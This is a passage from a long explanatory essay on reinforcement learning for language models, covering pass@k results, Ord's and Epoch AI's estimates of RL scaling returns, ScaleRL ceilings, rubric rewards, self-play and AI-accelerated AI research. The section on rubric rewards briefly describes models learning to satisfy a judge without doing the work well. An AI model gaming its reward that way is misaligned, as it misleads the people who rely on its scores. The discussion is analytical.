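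Their explanation separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. In their mathematical model, RL shifts probability towards strategies that work on the training problems, and the shift carries over to other problems that the network represents in a similar way. In the limit, for a new problem, RL keeps only the set S of strategies that have the most support from similar training problems. Within S, their relative probabilities stay as they were:

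P_RL(z) = P_base(z) / P_base(S) if strategy z is in S, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a base model tries exhaustive search 60% of the time, algebra 39% and a symmetry argument 1%, and carries out each method without mistakes. If RL reinforces algebra and symmetry equally but not exhaustive search, the model ends up using algebra 97.5% of the time and symmetry 2.5%. On a new problem that only symmetry solves, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds (pass@64) rises from 47% to 80%. On a problem that only exhaustive search solves, the chance of success per attempt falls from 60% to zero. The same training can therefore widen the range of problems the model solves on one test and narrow it on another.

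This reconciles the results of Yue and colleagues with those of *ProRL*. At N attempts, the score is most sensitive to problems with a success rate near 1/N. RL raises the score if it lifts the success rate on many problems from well below 1/N to above it, which is more likely on a test where the base model rarely succeeds. The score falls if RL suppresses strategies that the base model needed. The mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show that RL never creates a new one, but it does show that a higher pass@k is not enough to prove that RL has.

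### Open mathematical problems in 2026

By late 2026, OpenAI was claiming results far beyond anything in these experiments, most prominently a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that the solution took 88 hours and that OpenAI has also released hundreds of other important results.

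For both claims, Patel links to OpenAI's own announcements. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released", that many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI says results without a formal proof could contain errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, so it can't have accepted the Navier–Stokes solution yet.

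Open problems are also not always hard. Earlier in 2026, AI systems solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Patel notes that this may have been because nobody had seriously tried them or because a similar solution was already in the literature. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

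If the main results hold up, any ceiling set by the base model would have to lie above what human mathematicians had managed on those problems, at least where a proof is the goal. But the results do not show how much RL contributed. A system that works for 88 hours can try many approaches and discard those that fail, much like sampling with a large k. A base model with rare but useful ideas might therefore gain a great deal from the search alone. Better pre-training and tools could also account for part of the success. To measure RL's contribution, OpenAI would have to run the base model on the same problems with the same tools, computing time and method of checking.

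## What does more training compute buy?

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which the finished model uses to produce its answers. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The charts are among the few public data on what a leading developer gains from more RL. OpenAI added only that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those on pre-training.

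Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same number. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such charts can look like healthy progress while the compute needed for each further gain grows exponentially. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, the next 15 points take a hundred times the original compute.

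### Two slopes

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, November 2025) compares how o1's accuracy rises with RL compute and with inference compute. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while increasing inference compute 100-fold raised it from about 20% to 80%. Plotted on a logarithmic compute axis, the RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute (10²) therefore takes about 10,000 times more RL compute (10⁴), and ten times more RL compute improves accuracy about as much as three times more inference compute.

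The figure of 10,000 is approximate. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times the compute. The slope is in an exponent, so a small error in reading the chart greatly changes the estimate.

Ord checked the rule against later charts. In one from the launch of o3, AIME accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute grows by four orders of magnitude over the training of o1 and o3. He also compared how many tokens models needed to reach a given score. o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord infers the increase from this result, and a better base model could have had the same effect.

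RL also changes how much a model can gain from inference compute. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. With answers of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 was only a little better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Developers pay for long chains of thought every time someone asks a question, in addition to the one-time cost of RL.

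### Information per rollout

Ord had suggested a reason for the poor returns a month earlier, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A reward that can only be 0 or 1 gives the model at most one bit of information per rollout. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

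This equals 1 when p is 50%, 0.81 when p is 25%, and only 0.08 when p is 1%, because almost every rollout then fails and an expected failure provides very little information.

Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for a long rollout around the time of o1, which gives reinforcement learning less than 0.0001 bits per token. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Identifying one token among the 100,000 or so in a model's vocabulary takes about 16 bits, and even a well-trained model gets about 3 bits from each, since it can't predict the text perfectly. Pre-training therefore offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is at least 3 million.

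These are limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn less. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some bits are also much more useful than others, as Ord acknowledges. Knowing whether a program works is useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment mostly isn't. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, about whether its answers were correct, yet its AIME accuracy more than quadrupled. Such a large gain from so little information is easier to explain if RL mainly sharpened abilities that the base model already had.

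Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than the depth. DeepMind's RL systems became superhuman at Go or at individual Atari games, but learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically in mind. If Ord is right, gains from RL will stay close to the tasks that developers train on. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues tested two models, and mathematical training raised one model's single-attempt planning score and lowered the other's.

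### The end of cheap RL

RL could be inefficient and still be a bargain, because developers started with so little of it. Suppose RL uses a share s of the compute that went into pre-training. Ten times as much RL then multiplies the total training compute by (1 + 10s) / (1 + s):

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
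| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times as much |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. With 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have got an improvement equivalent to using three times as many tokens in every answer. By the third row, a similar improvement takes more than five times the whole training compute budget. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that its RL compute already matched its pre-training compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that point. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL, and after that no more gains from small increases in total training compute.

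He also estimated how much RL it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to involve about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in training has roughly the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Getting the same gain from RL would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or a million-fold increase. To scale up that far from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, a developer would have to replace each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips and use five years of the world's electricity.

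That conclusion comes from multiplying one rough estimate by another, so the number is uncertain. If RL needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as inference, rather than twice as many, the number would fall from a million to about 30,000, which no developer could afford soon either.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, replied to Ord in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that on tasks a model can already solve, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL. It disagrees with Ord about the figure of 10,000 and about how long the extra costs will last.

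The figure comes from a handful of points on charts whose original versions had no numbers on the compute axis. It also describes the algorithms of 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of its costs, and algorithms have probably improved since. Epoch AI gives the example of ScaleRL, a training recipe by Khatri and colleagues, whose slope was more than twice GRPO's on comparable tests. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so the same ratio may not hold for a leading model. But if a better algorithm did double the slope of o1's RL line, RL would become as efficient as inference, and a 100-fold increase in RL compute would achieve what Ord thought required a 10,000-fold increase.

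Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If prices fall 5 to 10 times a year, an answer that now costs 30 times as much as before would return to its old price in about a year and a half to two years.

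Some of this fall may be an artefact of benchmarks. Developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will never be good general agents, which would limit how far the fall can go.

Falling prices are a good answer to the worry that reasoning models will stay expensive, but a weaker answer to the worry that progress will slow. They make existing abilities cheaper, but getting new ones still means paying for more RL, longer answers or a better base model. How much that matters depends on the task. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs a system $50,000 to do would cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline. If nobody could do the job before, $50,000 may be acceptable from the start.

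### Curves with a ceiling

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the straight lines in o1's charts have to bend somewhere. Ord assumes they are the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues wrote down such a curve for RL and tested whether it predicts the result of a long training run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The symbols have these meanings:

- R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start.
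- A is the ceiling, the level that accuracy approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

In an illustrative example, a model starts at a score of 0.25, its ceiling is 0.61, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). After 2,000 GPU-hours, it has made half of its gain and scores 0.43. It scores 0.58 after 20,000 GPU-hours and 0.61 after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 0.15 to the score, and the second adds 0.03.

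Real runs can level off even faster. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.610, a B of 1.92 and a C_mid of 2,542 for ScaleRL with its standard settings. With those values, the model makes half of its gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours and 90% by about 8,000.

For their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they measured its accuracy on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely towards a predicted ceiling of 0.645. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

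The test was easier than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the researchers were predicting the flat part of the curve over only a doubling of compute. A developer can use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run, but it gives little indication of what a thousand times more compute would do.

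The ceiling itself is easy to misread. It means that more of the same training would not take this model much past 64.5% on problems like these. It does not limit what RL could do with another model or recipe, because the ceiling moves:

| Setting | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 |
| Larger batches | 0.645 |
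| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 |

Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error at about 0.02, so these differences are probably real. The larger model also surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. An earlier version of the recipe had a ceiling of 0.52, partly because of rounding error. The researchers raised the ceiling to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer.

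A ceiling also depends on the problems. Any competent model will soon score 100% on school arithmetic, and further training can't raise that score, even though the model may still have a great deal to learn. A developer then needs harder tasks with reliable rewards to get more out of RL. A high ceiling in mathematics is little evidence of a high ceiling on work that no program can check.

### Predictions in other settings

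Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, without leveling off. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that were not in the training data. These are Meta's claims about its own model, and Meta did not publish the amount of compute, so readers cannot compare the slope with o1's.

A straight-line fit is also poor evidence that there is no ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of their own training runs, and the two fit almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming problems began to level off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores more reliably than programming and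 planning scores.

Another of Meta's results bears on Ord's point about costs. Meta penalised the model for long thinking during RL. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and became even more accurate. RL can therefore make answers shorter as well as longer if the reward penalises long thinking.

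Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested predictions over a much wider range of compute. They trained small agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average reward was hard to predict, so they compared agents in pairs on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent would therefore beat one trained with a tenth as much compute about 80% of the time.

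These trends were fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations. Their predictions for runs of 10¹⁹ operations were about 80 points too high in both games, which is a fairly small error for a hundredfold extrapolation. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it used over 30 times as much data.

Zheng and colleagues argue against the idea that scaling laws exist for arbitrary RL environments. In the game Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one as compute increased, and the larger one regained its lead only with still more compute. The researchers think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped when they discovered that entering a dungeon was more rewarding. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a bigger network, and the smaller one had the advantage of playing more of the game for the same compute.

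The explanation is a conjecture about one game and one algorithm, although the agents' behaviour during training supports it. But in any RL setting, an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences next, so a change in behaviour can change what there is to learn. A scaling curve that fits competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how RL would improve a model at running a laboratory.

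### Ord's forecast and the progress of 2026

Two broad measures of AI capability kept rising after Ord's forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warns that METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose from 150 for GPT-5, according to "AI capabilities progress has sped up", to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, according to "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to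 the rate Epoch AI reports for the period since late 2024.

There was no obvious slowdown, but Ord had not predicted one for 2026. His forecast allowed for one or two more jumps from RL. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", partly because a large amount of new compute was about to arrive. He also thought METR's horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on inference. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he argues that much of this growth reflects higher spending, and that progress per dollar has been considerably slower.

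Pre-training has improved as well. Meta says its new pre-training method reaches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. If other developers made similar gains, better base models could account for much of the progress in 2026. Outsiders can't separate the effect of better pre-training from that of RL because, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out, most leading developers disclose little about their RL training.

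The progress of 2026 is therefore compatible with both Ord's estimate of the returns to RL and a much more favourable one. A developer could distinguish them by publishing one base model's scores at several stages of RL, all measured with the same limit on answer length, along with the compute spent at each stage.

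## How could the method be extended to superintelligence?

More compute helps only while a model still has something to learn from its training tasks. Researchers have proposed five main ways to extend RL: giving models longer tasks in simulation, rewarding work that no program can check, letting models set their own tasks, continuing training after release, and using the models to do AI research.

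Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. RL is not one of the four, but it could contribute to each of them:

| Pathway | What RL could contribute |
|---|---|
| Scaling up compute, models and data | New data from interaction when human text runs short |
| New kinds of algorithm | Systems that learn mainly from interaction instead of from text |
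| Many agents working together | Training in which other agents keep making the task harder |
| Recursive improvement | Models that produce better data, code and designs for their successors |

They report fairly broad agreement that today's methods cannot reach even human-level AI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that seeks only food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and deal with rivals. Perception, memory, planning and social skill would then need no separate training objectives, provided the environment was rich enough to require them. The paper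 gave no algorithm and no estimate of how much experience an agent would need.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, shows what a perfect reward maximiser would do. It treats every computable environment, reward function included, as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones more weight. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, AIXI initially treats the first as 2³ = 8 times as likely. If each observation is twice as probable in the second environment as in the first, the two are equally likely after three observations. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward across the environments that remain possible. It explores without instruction, because information can help it earn more reward later.

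The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed scores a policy π in the same terms:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program describing it, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. No agent can beat AIXI on this measure. This supports *Reward is enough* less than it seems to, because the measure counts only reward. AIXI is also impossible to build, because no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. Brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing compute for each further gain.

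Genewein and colleagues still see nothing in the theory that rules out reaching superintelligence with current methods. Recent work suggests that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and pre-training on text is a limited way of building a general predictor. RL and planning would then turn the predictor into an agent. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question the assumption that a reward can express any goal. They draw on Bowling and colleagues (2023), who found that a reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires a person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks justice and happiness are incomparable violates it. Another axiom rules out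 some common attitudes to risk.

These limits matter more for choosing an ethical goal than for building a capable system. Winning at chess and proving a theorem both fit the axioms, so a system could become extremely capable while pursuing only such goals. But Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as something that can stop once it finds a solution. This objection concerns capability, since it applies to any model whose developer freezes its weights at release.

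### More and longer simulated tasks

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the leading developers are mainly betting that models trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will pick up general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. An environment might be a software project with a missing feature or an imitation of an online shop. The algorithm can be much the same as the one that produced R1-Zero.

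DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), which Genewein and colleagues cite as a success, is good evidence that training on varied tasks can teach a system to learn new ones. DeepMind generated an enormous range of training tasks in a simulated 3D world. When the trained agent met an unfamiliar task there, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did, with no further change to its weights. But the new tasks took place in the same simple world as the old ones, which is a much smaller change than moving from a software project to a law firm.

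Patel's objection starts from models' slow progress at operating ordinary websites and programs. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet models have improved much faster at coding. He thinks this is because a training task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. GRPO depends on this, since it compares several rollouts on the same question. A thousand agents can each have a copy of the same software project, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them.

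Building a company or winning an election is much harder to repeat. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. A model that learned at R1-Zero's rate would need to found millions of companies.

For websites, a good reply is that models that are good at coding could build accurate copies of common applications. Patel expects fast progress once they can. For elections, the developers have to hope that skills from simulated tasks carry over, which Patel regards as an open question. He finds one discouraging hint in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when they handle longer contexts than they trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

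Real environments are also unreliable. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an agent that has to buy supplies in six steps, from finding a seller to verifying delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the purchase succeeds only 53% of the time, and if each works 80% of the time, only 26%. Stale stock lists and shuffled search results can cause such failures however good the agent is.

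The two researchers work at Alibaba and recommend training agents on commercial supply platforms, which are close to their employer's business. Their calculation also assumes that the agent never retries. If it could notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same odds, the figures would rise to 94% and 78%. Retrying wouldn't help with a step that can't be undone, such as paying the wrong supplier.

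### Rewards where no automatic checker exists

Most professional work has no answer key. A developer can instead write a rubric for each task, which is a list of criteria with weights, and have another language model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For a question about chest pain, telling the patient to seek urgent care might have a weight of 5, naming the likely causes 3, and using plain language 1. An answer that meets the first and last criteria but not the second gets 6/9, or 0.67. The rest of the training step can stay as it was.

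Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that stronger models had written with the help of reference answers. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose judge gave each answer one overall mark. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was 7%. Giving a judge specific things to look for therefore seems to help.

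The main worry is that the model will learn to satisfy the judge without doing the work well. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason. Even with a fairly good judge, the problem gets worse on hard tasks because correct answers are rarer. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are correct, about 95% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. If only 1% of the model's answers are correct, that figure falls to about 17%, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. This is a serious problem for a developer trying to push a model past its present ability, who most wants to reward rare successes.

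Checking work can be much easier than doing it, so a weaker judge may still be good enough, especially with tools. A rubric can also contain expert knowledge that the judge lacks. Using a rubric worked in the medical experiment because people already had good answers to the questions, but nobody could write a reference answer for research that no human can do. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall recursive improvement. They expect AI to help produce and grade far more tests, but still consider reliable evaluation of general, superhuman work unsolved.

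### Self-play and self-made tasks

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go without studying a single human game. Its designers gave it only the rules. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things, a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. A search then uses both to explore possible continuations, and its preferences among the moves, π, are usually better than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays against itself with these improved preferences. After the game ends with result z, training reduces

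(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term brings the estimate closer to the real result. The second teaches the network to guess immediately what the search had worked out. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves still, so the system always has a teacher slightly stronger than itself and an opponent at its own level.

In a 2018 paper in Science, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. An earlier experiment with AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, compared learning from expert games with learning by self-play. The network trained on expert games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-play version beat it at Go within a day.

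Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes very little compute to run. Language models face a wider range of tasks, and no complete set of rules covers those tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) carried over part of the idea. One model invents programming puzzles and solves them. In each puzzle, it must predict a short program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter checks the puzzles and the solutions.

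The model's reward for setting a puzzle depends on s, the average success rate over several attempts to solve it. The reward is 1 − s if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none do, which discourages the model from setting trivial or impossible puzzles. A puzzle solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in 7 of 8 earns 0.125. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward puzzles that it can only just solve.

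This method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score by 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.0 on programming tests, without any human-written training problems. The mathematics result is more interesting because the model had practised only on programs. Larger models also gained more, with the average across both subjects rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

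"Zero" refers only to the RL stage, though. The base model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, so RL may mostly have improved how well it used what it already knew. The experiment also doesn't show that training on self-made puzzles would keep producing useful skills. Beating a stronger chess opponent always means playing better chess, but a model can learn to solve harder puzzles without learning anything that matters outside programming.

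Genewein and colleagues note that models can also stop improving, or even get worse, when they are repeatedly trained on text they have generated. They propose improving the text before training on it, much as AlphaZero's search improves its choice of moves. A model spends extra compute improving its answers, and developers train the next model on the improved versions, which can be better than anything the old model would have written straight away. This still requires a way to tell which answers are improvements, which is again the weak point outside mathematics and programming.

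### Learning that continues after release

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton propose learning from experience as an alternative to human data. They expect the next great advances to come from agents that act directly on the world, learn from the consequences, and adapt over months or years instead of being limited to short conversations. A fitness assistant, for example, could be rewarded based on a user's heart rate and sleep, with the user's feedback determining how much each measurement counts. Critics objected to how the essay handled safety.

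They use AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems, as an example of what experience can add. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through RL. AlphaProof supports the case for moving beyond human data, but it learned in a formal system where a computer could check every proof immediately. It is much weaker evidence for learning from a user's sleep, where each result takes a night and many things besides the assistant's advice affect it.

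Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience, and Sutton is working on continual learning with Khurram Javed at Oak Lab. Patel, who is outside these groups, makes the economic case for this kind of learning. He estimates that developers use 30 to 50% of their compute to run models for users, and the models learn almost nothing lasting from it. Their training lacks information about what goes on inside the organisations that use them and which mistakes they tend to make there.

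Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of image-recognition tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th. Continually resetting a small number of the network's least useful units largely prevented the decline, so this obstacle at least has a promising remedy.

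The shortage of real experience is harder to fix. RL needs a great many attempts, but a real job provides few, and its conditions keep changing. Copies of a model could pool what they learn, which Genewein and colleagues list among machines' advantages over people. If a million copies each worked for an hour, they would together gain about 114 years of experience. But copies working for different users would not all be attempting the same task, so the model would still have to learn much more from each attempt.

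Some developers think none of this is necessary, because a model can already learn within a session by keeping what it has read in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Patel reports the argument that if new employees need six months to become useful, one could try to fit six months of experience into the context. He doubts this will scale, because a model that kept all its experience in full would need an ever-growing record. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalise.

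### AI that does AI research

Parts of AI research suit RL well. A developer can reward an agent for making a training program run faster, and can start hundreds of attempts from the same code. If better agents speed up work on their successors, progress could build on itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to take on a growing share of research, and in October 2025 he said deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research.

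The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those central figures, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

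The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the gain might also apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. RL works best on those tasks, so the assessment provides little evidence about messier work.

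Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

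Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures: in informal polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic had reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and it is a large assumption that the code was as good and as concise.

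The result still surprised some forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

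The futurist Ramez Naam, writing before METR's assessment, argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model helps to show what that means. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement f times as large. The total is then

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

as long as f is below 1. If the loop is 5 times too weak, f is 0.2 and the total is 1.25. If it is 10 times too weak, f is 0.1 and the total is 1.11. AI's help then makes each advance somewhat larger, but the effect dies out. Only when f reaches 1 does the loop keep going without any other source of progress. Naam's own estimate rests on a more detailed model, and he says that better data could change it.

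He bases his doubts partly on OpenAI's figures for real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. At that rate, they would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row without help about 22% of the time. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, while Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's coding tasks at a length of three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that benchmark results are a poor guide to performance in research.

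METR's finding does not refute Naam, because a company could double its speed with better tools and then stay at that speed. The important question is whether each new generation of models increases the speed by more than the last one did. METR's staff thought AI's contribution had been growing, and they saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and were not confident. I expect f to be higher now than the figures available to Naam suggested, but one year of partly secret data from one company can't establish that it is close to 1.

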